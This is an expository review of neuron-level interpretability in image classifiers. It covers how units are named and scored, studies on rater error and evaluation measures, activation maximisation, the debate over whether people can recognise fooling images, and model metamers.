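Unit 43 shows why a threshold of zero is a weak basis for confirming a unit's name. The unit fires on nearly all images of a central reservation, the strip that divides the two directions of a road. But it also fires on 85% of images without one, so its informedness is only 0.11. A unit that fires this often will pass an 80% test for almost any label. Unit 43 also passed for "mountain", firing on 99.4% of mountain images.

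Raising the threshold to 60% of the maximum cuts unit 43's false positive rate to 2.9%. A higher threshold can reduce false positives simply by making a unit fire less. Dalal and colleagues report how often the unit fires for central reservations only at the zero threshold, so their results do not show how many it still detects at 60%. There is some evidence that the unit responds more strongly to central reservations than to other things. In the images kept for the statistical test, its median activation was 8.08 for central reservations and 3.60 for everything else.

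### Requiring several units to fire

Researchers can also reduce false positives by requiring several units to fire on the same image. Four units in the layer had labels related to skyscrapers. Dalal and colleagues measured how often different combinations of them fired together, here with a threshold of zero:

| Units that must all fire | Target | Non-target | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 0.44 |
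| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 0.28 |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 0.43 |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 0.66 |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.67 |

Combining the first three units is clearly worthwhile because it almost halves the best single unit's false positive rate and misses few extra skyscrapers. Adding a fourth, unit 26, more than halves the rate again, but the group then misses about one skyscraper in five, so informedness hardly changes. Whether to include unit 26 depends on which is worse, a missed skyscraper or a false alarm.

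The units' false positives are not independent. If they were, units 22, 54 and 63 would fire together on about 20% of non-target images (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516). They fire together on 29%, which suggests that some images without skyscrapers tend to activate all three. Adding more units that tend to fire on the same images would therefore help less than we would expect from their individual false positive rates.

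### Checking the margins on annotated photographs

Dalal and colleagues call the non-target rate at a given threshold the label's error margin. They had measured these margins on images from Google and wanted to know whether they would hold for ADE20K photographs. ADE20K's existing object labels were too incomplete for this, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to add to them. The workers annotated 1,050 randomly chosen photographs in 35 batches of 30, with five people per batch. For each photograph, they ticked every concept that applied from a fixed list. The paper does not explain how the researchers settled disagreements among the five.

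A margin holds if the unit's false positive rate on ADE20K is no higher than it was on the Google images. The margins failed for 5 of the 33 labels at a threshold of zero, 5 at 20%, 15 at 40% and 18 at 60%. Buffet failed at every threshold, and at the 20% threshold its false positive rate rose from 12.4% on the Google images to 25.8% on ADE20K. Cross walk held at zero, but its rate at the 40% threshold rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. At the 60% threshold, the failures were small in absolute terms, since no label had a false positive rate above 4%.

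The researchers give a more favourable verdict because they used a different test. They treated a label as confirmed at a threshold if a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, found higher activations for the Google images than for the ADE20K ones. But the ADE20K activations can rank lower overall and still exceed a particular threshold more often. Of the 23 labels confirmed at the 60% threshold, 11 had a higher false positive rate on ADE20K than on Google. A further test on the confirmed labels as a group is also less conclusive than the main text indicates. The main text gives a p-value below 0.05 at the 60% threshold, but the appendix gives 0.058.

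The buffet failure may be partly due to the word's ambiguity. A buffet can be a sideboard or a table of food, and an image search may not return the kind that appears in ADE20K. In the earlier study, the top description for unit 62 was "sideboard", but the unit fired on only 21% of sideboard images. Dalal and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model, as another way of naming units. Its label for unit 62 was "Dining Room", and the unit fired on 95% of dining room images. So unit 62 may respond to dining scenes, whether or not they contain a buffet.

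### How often is a buffet firing wrong?

Dalal and colleagues want error margins to help users tell what the network has detected. They say that if unit 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum activation, it has detected a buffet, and that this is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the false positive rate, not the false discovery proportion, which also depends on how common buffets are.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 images show a buffet, and the unit fires on 83.6% of those. That rate is generous because it is the true positive rate at a threshold of zero, and raising the threshold can only lower it.

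- Correct firings: 83.6% of 100 buffet images, or about 84.
- Wrong firings: 12.4% of 9,900 other images, or about 1,225.
- Share of firings that are wrong: 1,225 / 1,309, or about 94%.

With the same two rates, the claim of 12.4% would be true only if about 51% of all images showed a buffet.

The ADE20K test allows a check without an assumed base rate. The percentages for buffet fit only one number of non-buffet photographs, 887, and the unit fired on 229 of them at the 20% threshold. At most 163 of the 1,050 photographs therefore show a buffet. Even if the unit fired on all 163, 58% of its firings (229 of 392) would be wrong. This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's figures.

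A higher threshold helps, though less than the margins imply. At 60% of the maximum, unit 62's margin is 0.8%, but with a 1% base rate and the same generous true positive rate, about half of its firings would still be wrong. The four skyscraper units together do similarly well at 20%, where their false positive rate is 0.9%. To interpret a firing, a user needs the margin, the true positive rate at the same threshold, and a realistic base rate.

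### A second network and dataset

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the naming procedure with a different classifier, InceptionV3, on SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs. They again studied 64 units and confirmed names for 32, of which 29 also had significantly higher activations for target images than for others.

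The 32 confirmed units fired on an average of 53% of non-target images, ranging from 23.4% for "crosswalk" to 77.9% for "fence". These rates evidently count any activation above zero, because every unit that fired on fewer than half of the non-target images in the statistical test had a median non-target activation of exactly zero. The study thus shows that the procedure can find names for many units in another network, but for most of them, firing alone is weak evidence that the named concept is in the image.

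Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 units with 19 in ADE20K from the earlier study, but that study had 20 confirmed units, with 19 distinct labels. The 32 units have 24 distinct labels, because six units have the label "snowy_mountain" and three other labels occur twice. Counted in the same way, the increase is from 20 to 32 units, or from 19 to 24 labels.

### The same scene, real and generated

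People can see something in a picture even when a neuron's activation is low, as the Monarch photographs with zero activation showed. Generated pictures provide another example. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) used Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, to make two counterparts of each of 793 photographs from SUN2012. They made one from only a text prompt that listed the scene and its objects, and the other by also giving the generator the photograph, which it altered while roughly preserving the layout.

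The researchers retrained the classifier and repeated the naming procedure, which this time confirmed 25 units. They then compared each unit's average activation for the photographs with its average for the generated pictures:

| Type of generated picture | Units with lower activation, of 64 | Confirmed units with lower activation, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| From text alone | 42 | 16 |
| From text and the photograph | 53 | 21 |

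If generation made no systematic difference, about half the units would have lower activations. The share for pictures made from text alone is modestly above half, while the other result is much clearer.

Some of the study's larger effects come partly from how the comparison was set up. For each photograph, Sen Sarma and colleagues selected the units that reached at least 80% of their maximum, then counted how many of those units also did so for the generated picture. On average, 0.80 units per photograph met the threshold. Only 0.06 of these still met it for pictures made from text alone, and 0.16 for those made from the photograph. But the count could not rise, because the researchers had selected only units that already fired strongly on the photograph. Medium-strength JPEG compression of the photographs also lowered activations in this test, though it did not reproduce the broader pattern.

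The pairs are also not perfectly matched. The text prompt, as printed, specifies an "interior" even though half of the ten scene types are outdoors, such as highways and snowy mountains. The pictures based on photographs avoid this problem, but some are visibly distorted, especially where the original was low-resolution. Mildly blurring real photographs did not fully reproduce the differences, so poor image quality probably explains only part of them.

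The crosswalk unit in the ADE20K study is a smaller example of the same effect. Most of the crosswalk images that Dalal and colleagues found had failed to activate it were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. A person can recognise a crosswalk in either, but a threshold that works for photographs may miss many of the computer-generated images.

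## Which measures tell a good description of a unit from a bad one

The studies so far scored units by top-60 precision, CCMAS, IoU, coverage or the true positive rate. The same unit often did well on one measure and badly on another. A researcher choosing between candidate names for a unit needs a score that drops when the name is wrong. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures for this property and found that most lack it.

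They first reduce every evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. The activation vector lists the unit's activation for each input. The concept vector lists a 1 if the input contains the concept and a 0 if it doesn't, or the fraction of raters who think it does. A measure is a formula that turns the two lists into a score.

Their introductory example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An invented "pets" unit fires on the first three only. With the unit as the detector, four possible names score as follows:

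| Name | Precision | True positive rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Precision cannot separate "pet" from "animal", because every firing lands on an animal. The true positive rate cannot separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because the unit fires on all of them. IoU picks out the right name. (The paper calls the first column recall and the second precision.)

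### Deleting labels and adding them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. Both start from a unit and its correct concept, or the best available one. The missing-labels test simulates a name that is too narrow by deleting each concept label with probability one half. The extra-labels test simulates a name that is too broad by adding labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many. A good measure should give a lower score after either change.

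The effect is easiest to see with a perfect lighthouse unit, which fires on all 100 lighthouses among 100,000 images and on nothing else. These scores follow from the definitions:

| Measure | Correct labels | 50 labels deleted | 100 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AUC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
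| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is low if either is low. It always ranks names in the same order as IoU does.

The AUC hardly changes when half the labels disappear. The unit still fires on every image that has a label, so its true positive rate stays at 100%. The 50 lighthouses without labels now count as false positives, but they are part of a group of 99,950 images without the label. The false positive rate therefore rises from zero to only 0.05%, and the formula for a detector with a single threshold gives

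AUC = (1 − 0.0005 + 1) / 2 = 0.99975

If f is the share of inputs that contain the concept, the AUC of a perfect unit falls by f / (2(2 − f)). That is 0.17 for a concept in half of all inputs, 0.026 for one in ten, and 0.00025 for one in a thousand. The drop is so small for rare concepts because the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, a property that is useful for other purposes. Informedness and balanced accuracy have the same weakness. CCMAS, which was not among the 18 measures, would drop only from 1 to 0.999 for the concept in one input in a thousand.

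The paper's "inverse AUC", which uses the unit to detect the concept, fails the missing-labels test. Its plain "AUC" uses the concept to predict whether the unit fires, and it fails the extra-labels test. In the lighthouse set, adding 100 false labels would lower the plain AUC only to 0.9995.

### Results on real units

The researchers ran both tests on vision and language models in eight settings, including output units, hidden units and units trained to detect a given concept. They scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if its score fell by that much for more than 90% of units, on average, in both tests, and if it also passed for simulated perfect units.

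The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on units whose concept is known, described below.

| Measure | Score fell, labels deleted | Score fell, labels added | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| Precision-recall area, concept as predictor | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
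| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy, unit as detector | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.809 |
| True positive rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC, concept as predictor | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| AUC, unit as detector | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.757 |
| Precision-recall area, unit as detector | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | 0.672 |

The first five measures passed. The area under the precision-recall curve, with the unit as detector, corresponds to the plot Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend. This measure is borderline because it failed only for simulated units whose concept appears in about half of all inputs, so it remains usable for rare concepts.

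Judging a unit by the inputs that activate it most measures precision, and adding false labels never lowered that score. Researchers like this method because they need labels only for the inputs on which the unit fires. As a compromise, researchers studying language models often mix strongly activating inputs with random ones. This also failed, even with correlation as the measure, because it gives the strongest activations far too much weight unless researchers correct for it.

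The Concept Induction check from the previous section has the opposite weakness. Its 80% rule applies to a true positive rate, so it cannot reject a name for being too narrow.

Random deletions only roughly imitate a bad description, since nobody would describe a unit as detecting "a random half of all lighthouses". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier using real narrower and broader categories, such as a class and the group of animals it belongs to, and the measures that had passed before passed again.

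Deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of a scene classifier's output units, a poor result that the averages don't show. A very high threshold may be the reason. For example, AlexNet's Monarch unit 1199 has an F1 of only 0.091 at the top-60 threshold. Deleting half the Monarch labels would lower it to about 0.087, and random variation in which labels are deleted could easily outweigh such a small change. Correlation, which doesn't use a threshold, fell for at least 97% of units in every setting.

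### INVERT and CoSy

Two established methods use the AUC with the unit as detector. INVERT (Bykov et al., 2023) names a unit by searching for the class label, or logical combination of labels, with the highest AUC. CoSy (Kopf et al., 2024) evaluates names from other methods. It generates images from the name and compares the unit's activations on them with those on ordinary photographs, using the AUC and the difference in average activation. The difference in average activation also failed the missing-labels test.

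The finding is a reason for caution about INVERT. If a unit responds to all dogs, "poodle" can have nearly the same AUC as "dog", because other dogs are a tiny fraction of the images without poodles.

CoSy is a harder case because its concept labels are incomplete. It treats every ordinary photograph as lacking the concept, although some will contain it. A measure sensitive to missing labels would therefore give good descriptions lower scores. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that the AUC suits such data, but they advise against relying on it alone. They suggest measuring the true positive rate on generated images and precision on real ones, then combining the two into F1. They also tried the harmonic mean of the two kinds of AUC, which passed for simulated units and for the output units of one network but narrowly missed the 90% threshold for hidden units in ResNet-50.

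### Units whose concept is known

The researchers' other experiment used units with a known correct name, mostly output units, which a network's training ties to a particular class or word. With each measure, they scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate name and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarized each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation came first, and both kinds of AUC scored well below it.

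This broadly supports the first set of tests, but the passing and failing measures are less clearly separated. The true positive rate failed the missing-labels test, yet it scored 0.804, barely below F1's 0.814.

Precision depended heavily on the candidate names. It scored 0.999 when the only candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the researchers added broader categories and units for them, it fell to 0.083, while correlation still scored 0.940. Precision is therefore a poor guide when a name could be too broad, which is nearly always possible for a hidden unit.

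Hidden units may also differ systematically from the units in this experiment, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on its ranking. They also say that passing the two label tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier lowered cosine similarity's score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other measures unchanged. The added constant doesn't affect what the network can do, since the next layer can cancel it. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

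ROC curves are still useful despite these tests. A pets unit fires on every dog, and a high AUC for "dog" correctly reflects that. Someone who wants to use the unit to find dogs still needs the curve to see how many extra false positives a lower threshold would produce. The AUC becomes misleading when a researcher takes it as evidence that "dog" describes everything the unit responds to.

### When the raters are wrong

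All of these measures assume a correct concept vector. If people supply the labels, their mistakes can largely determine the score for a rare concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often people mislabel images. They took five ResNet-50 units with clear names, such as "lizard", and had nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each of 300 images. The workers disagreed with the ImageNet label 13% of the time.

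Suppose one such worker labels the whole lighthouse set, with the same 13% error rate on every image. The worker marks 87 of the 100 lighthouses, but also 12,987 of the 99,900 other images, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the "lighthouse" labels are correct. Scored against these labels, a perfect lighthouse unit has a true positive rate of 0.7% and a correlation of only 0.07. Its precision is 87%, so in 13 of its 100 firings the unit appears to respond to nothing, although the image contains a lighthouse.

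More raters help, but slowly. If nine raters err independently and the majority decides, about 300 false labels remain alongside almost all of the 100 true ones, so about three labels in four are still wrong. Real errors will cluster on confusing images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten units with 600 images each and raised their earlier estimate of the error rate to about 23%. The ImageNet labels also contain some mistakes, so not every disagreement is a worker's error. But when three of the researchers labelled a sample themselves, their agreement with one another was 0.77, compared with 0.40 among the workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Careful raters would therefore probably remove much of the noise.

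### Choosing images and pooling answers

The group wanted to measure correlation, which in principle requires a label for every image. With three raters per image, labelling 50,000 images for a single unit and name would cost about $600. A small random sample can't replace the full set of labels, because if one image in a thousand contains the concept, a sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of including one.

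Their solution is importance sampling. SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, first estimates which images contain the concept. The researchers then choose images at random, but favour those likely to contribute most to the correlation, especially images that activate the unit strongly and seem to contain the concept. They weight each label by its image's probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection. An image ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. The mixed samples of top and random inputs lacked this correction.

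To deal with rater error, the researchers pool the answers using Bayes' rule. If η is the error rate and raters err independently, then

odds after the ratings = odds before × ((1 − η) / η)^(yes answers − no answers)

With η at 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 6.7. Two "yes" answers raise a starting probability of one in a thousand to only about 4%, but a majority vote would count the lighthouse as definitely present. If the starting probability is 50%, two "yes" answers raise it to 98%. The researchers tried using the same starting probability for every image and using SigLIP's estimate for each image. Using SigLIP's estimates gave more accurate results, but those results combine human and machine judgement.

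Oikarinen and colleagues first estimated that importance sampling cut the number of images needed about 30-fold and that pooling cut the number of ratings about 5-fold. *Beyond Top Activations* lowers these estimates to about 13-fold and 3-fold, or about 40-fold combined. These savings still make a study of 1,000 pairs of units and names affordable, at $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

### Which naming methods did best

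The 2025 study compared five naming methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations fits concepts to a unit's whole range of activations, though here it could use only one concept per unit. CLIP-Dissect matches units to concepts with the help of CLIP. INVERT was also restricted to one label. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write descriptions. The scores are average correlations, first with the same starting probability for every image and then with SigLIP's estimates:

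| Method | ResNet-50, same start | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, same start | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column and did so again in the larger 2026 study. The language-model methods did not beat the simpler ones overall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model methods focus on the strongest activations, so their descriptions are too specific for the weaker ones, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit.

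The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the fact that it leads. This version of the method uses SigLIP to choose its names, so it may gain an advantage when SigLIP also helps to decide which labels are right. When every image has the same starting probability, its lead over the runner-up in each network is about 1.2 standard errors. Without SigLIP's estimates, its lead over CLIP-Dissect in the larger study was not statistically significant (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16), but its leads over the other three methods were significant.

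Even the best average correlations were only about 0.2, so knowing whether the concept is present accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater noise explains only part of these low scores. When SigLIP supplied all the labels instead of human raters, Linear Explanations still averaged only 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B-16. Letting it combine several concepts raised the scores to 0.38 and 0.35, so part of the problem is that one name is too narrow for many units. However, a few ViT-B-16 units exceeded 0.5 with a single name, including one that seems to fire only for Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

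## Synthesised images: strong activation, little that people can name

Photographs show only how a unit responds to things someone has photographed. Other inputs may activate it more strongly, and researchers can look for them with activation maximisation, which builds an image to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Viewers often cannot name anything in the resulting images, though how often depends heavily on how researchers make the images and what they ask the viewers.

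### How activation maximisation works

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) traces the method to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the goal is to find

x* = argmax a(x)

which means the image with the highest activation. The usual procedure is gradient ascent:

1. Start with random noise or a plain average image.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
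3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change to each pixel.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat, often hundreds of times.

The network stays fixed throughout, and only the image changes. Each step is

new image = old image + step size × gradient

This objective does not favour images that look like photographs. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that extreme pixel values and fine, regular patterns can produce high activations, so the synthesised image often looks like coloured static.

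Many tiny changes to an image can together raise a unit's activation a lot without forming a recognisable object. Suppose a simplified unit's activation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image, where each value runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.01 changes the activation by only 0.0001, but changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 15. These changes add a faint pattern that follows the signs of the weights and need not resemble any object. Real units are more complicated, but gradient ascent also raises their activation by adding up many tiny effects.

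Researchers can discourage such patterns by subtracting a penalty, for example one that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. They can also use an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They then search over the generator's input, z, and never change pixels directly:

z* = argmax a(G(z))

Here G(z) is the image the generator produces. Gale and colleagues used one such method, Plug & Play Generative Networks, in which z has 4,096 numbers. The method's full objective also includes terms for realism and diversity. They ran 200 steps for each image and made 100 images per unit.

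The generator makes the images easier to recognise but harder to interpret. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that it is unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator. If a unit responds only to pointed ears, a generator trained on photographs of dogs may add the rest of the dog.

### Asking viewers to name a common object

One published synthesised image, for a unit in AlexNet's conv5 layer, looks like a lighthouse. To find out how typical such images are, Gale and colleagues tested 3,299 panels, each showing 100 images synthesised for one unit. The panels covered all 256 conv5 units, 2,048 fc6 units and 995 of the 1,000 output units. Five or six of the 333 participants viewed each panel and said whether its images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

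For units where at least 80% of viewers said yes (four out of five or five out of six), the researchers compared the names with the ImageNet class of the photograph that activated the unit most and with the class that had the highest CCMAS. The last two columns cover only these units.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matches most active photograph | Name matches CCMAS class |
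|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

In conv5, 4.3% is only 11 units, so the 34.1% match rate is very uncertain (standard error 14.4 percentage points). Combining the two figures suggests that about 4 of the 256 conv5 units had a synthesised object that most viewers recognised and that matched the most active photograph. In fc6, about 15 of the 2,048 units did.

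These few hidden units are probably not due to chance. If every viewer of a conv5 panel had independently said yes 21.7% of the time, fewer than 1% of panels would have reached the 80% mark. Viewers who saw an object also mostly agreed on what it was. The names they gave overlapped by 89.5% in conv5 and 80.4% in fc6.

The output units serve as a control because their classes are known. Even for these units, about 40% of panels did not reach the 80% mark. A panel without a recognisable object is therefore weak evidence that the unit lacks an object category. But the method still produces recognisable objects far more often for output units than for hidden ones, so its failures cannot explain most of the difference between the two.

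A mismatch in names can also have several causes. Viewers of the panel for conv5 unit 183 all saw an object and named it "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The viewers' answer fits the photograph, so the mismatch here seems to come from CCMAS.

In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, about 60% of units passed the top-60 test with human raters, but those raters saw regions of real photographs and could name colours or materials, which Gale and colleagues did not count as common objects. The difference between 60% and 4% therefore combines the effect of synthesising the images with the effect of asking a stricter question.

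### Unrecognisable images that networks classify with confidence

Output units can also respond to images that look nothing like their class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images for AlexNet and for LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which works by trial and error:

1. Keep the best image found so far for each class.
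2. Pick one of these images at random and alter it slightly.
3. Run the new image through the network.
4. If it scores higher than the current best image for any class, put it in that image's place.

This search needs only the network's output and no gradient, which is why neuroscientists can run similar searches on neurons in monkeys.

Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. With direct encoding, every pixel can change independently, which gives images like television static. With indirect encoding, a small network calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical or repeating patterns. People had already used indirect encoding to breed pictures of recognisable objects by choosing the ones they liked, and the researchers had hoped that it would produce recognisable objects here too.

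For every digit, fewer than 50 generations of direct encoding produced images that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like digits. The static produced by direct encoding fooled AlexNet less easily. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. Indirect encoding reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural images. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

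Confidence is not quite the same as activation. It comes from the network's final step, the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(aₖ) / sum of exp(aⱼ) over all classes j

A high probability therefore requires a large lead over the other classes. If the other 999 outputs were all equal, class k would need a lead of about 16 to reach 99.99%, whatever its own activation was. In a "99.99% lion" image, the lion output far exceeds every other output, though some images of real lions may activate the lion unit more strongly.

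Many of the patterned images contain features of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues say that people would not name these classes unprompted but can often see the connection once they know the label. In many images, removing some of the repeated elements slightly lowered the network's confidence, so the repetition contributed to that confidence.

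The images also partly transfer between networks. When the researchers evolved images for one AlexNet and gave them to another that differed only in its random starting values, the second network gave the same top label to 64% of them on average. Both networks gave at least 99% confidence to only 6% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, about 17% to 21% kept the same label. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, but it means most of these images depend on details of one design.

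Training on the images as an extra "fooling" class gave mixed results. After 15 rounds of retraining, the search still produced images that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also classified as "fooling" 64% of the recognisable pictures that people had bred, so it had at least partly learned to detect the style of image.

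### Can people guess the network's label?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, objected that researchers had called such images unrecognisable after little testing on people. They showed 200 people 48 of the patterned images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and asked them to guess which one the network had chosen. Participants were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 98% of them did better than chance.

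The second label might have been too easy to rule out. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, even to someone who doesn't see a bagel. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran another experiment in which people chose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of participants did better than chance. In a third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% did better than chance. When the researchers dropped any mention of a machine and just asked, "What is this?", 90% did.

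In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that these percentages count people and give little information about how often each person agrees with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images.

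The average share of images on which people chose the network's label is more informative. The first four rows below come from Dujmović and colleagues' reanalysis, and the last two from their own experiment with 10 of the 48 images.

| Labels to choose from | Network's label chosen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
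| All 48, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| All 48, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Network's label and three random ones | 49.8% | 25% |
| Network's label and three similar-looking ones | 28.5% | 25% |

The drop from 74% to 10% looks dramatic, but most of it follows from the number of options. The sensitivity measure d′ allows a comparison. For a choice between two options,

d′ = √2 × z(share correct) = √2 × z(0.742) ≈ 0.92

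On the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone with this sensitivity would pick the right label from 48 about 12% of the time, close to the observed 10%. Participants seem to have seen about as much in the images in both experiments, so "74% agreement" and "90% disagreement" could both describe the same people and pictures.

The last two rows both have four options, so the fall in d′ from about 0.8 to about 0.1 has another cause. The network labelled one image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano" with over 99% confidence, even with all 999 other classes available. The similar-looking options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could apparently see that the image had something in common with a volcano, but not enough to tell it from other things with a glowing curve.

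Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar-looking labels by eye for the features they shared with the image. This makes near-chance performance less surprising, and it means that 28.5%, like 74%, is not a neutral measure of recognition. But the experiment does show that the features people used were too general to identify the class.

Agreement also depends on which images people see. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the ones most and least like the class. When the alternative labels were random, a new group chose the network's label well above chance for the images picked as most like their class, while another group chose it below chance for those picked as least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. Some images, such as one of a chain-link fence, look like their class, and they account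 for much of the average agreement.

The television-static images vary in the same way. Zhou and Firestone found 29% agreement, against 12.5% by chance, when people matched a label to one of eight static images from the 2014 study. They note that some of these images have a small object-like patch near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static with a standard attack on AlexNet and ResNet-18 and asked people to choose among three images. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

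The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. People can often extract some information about the network's label from a patterned image, and Zhou and Firestone were right that "totally unrecognisable" was too strong. But the information rarely amounts to recognition. When people chose among 48 labels, the network's label was on average only the ninth or tenth most popular choice. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) concerns slight changes to ordinary photographs, so it doesn't settle whether people recognise anything in patterned images.

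### Metamers: the same activations from a different image

Activation maximisation pushes a unit as high as possible, perhaps beyond any value that a photograph produces. Model metamers avoid this problem. A metamer is an input that differs physically from another but has the same effect on some system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks as follows:

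1. Run a natural image through the network and record all the activations at one stage, such as a layer.
2. Start a new image from white noise.
3. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent to reduce the difference between its activations at that stage and the recorded ones.
4. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of two random natural images and the network assigns both images to the same class.

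If A(x) stands for all the activations at the chosen stage and x₀ is the natural image, the procedure minimises a normalised version of the distance

‖A(x) − A(x₀)‖

The new image also matches the original at every later stage, because those stages receive nearly the same input, but it may differ at earlier stages. An early layer preserves most of a picture's detail, so its metamers look like the original. A later layer discards more detail, so a wider range of pictures can produce the same activations.

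Metamers match a whole layer, so they do not isolate what one unit responds to, but they still provide some evidence about single units. If a lighthouse unit in the matched layer fires on a photograph, it should fire about as strongly on the photograph's metamer. The correlation between the layer's activations on the two images was typically close to 1, although this could hide a poor match for a few units. So even when people cannot recognise a metamer, the units in that layer respond to it roughly as they do to the recognisable photograph.

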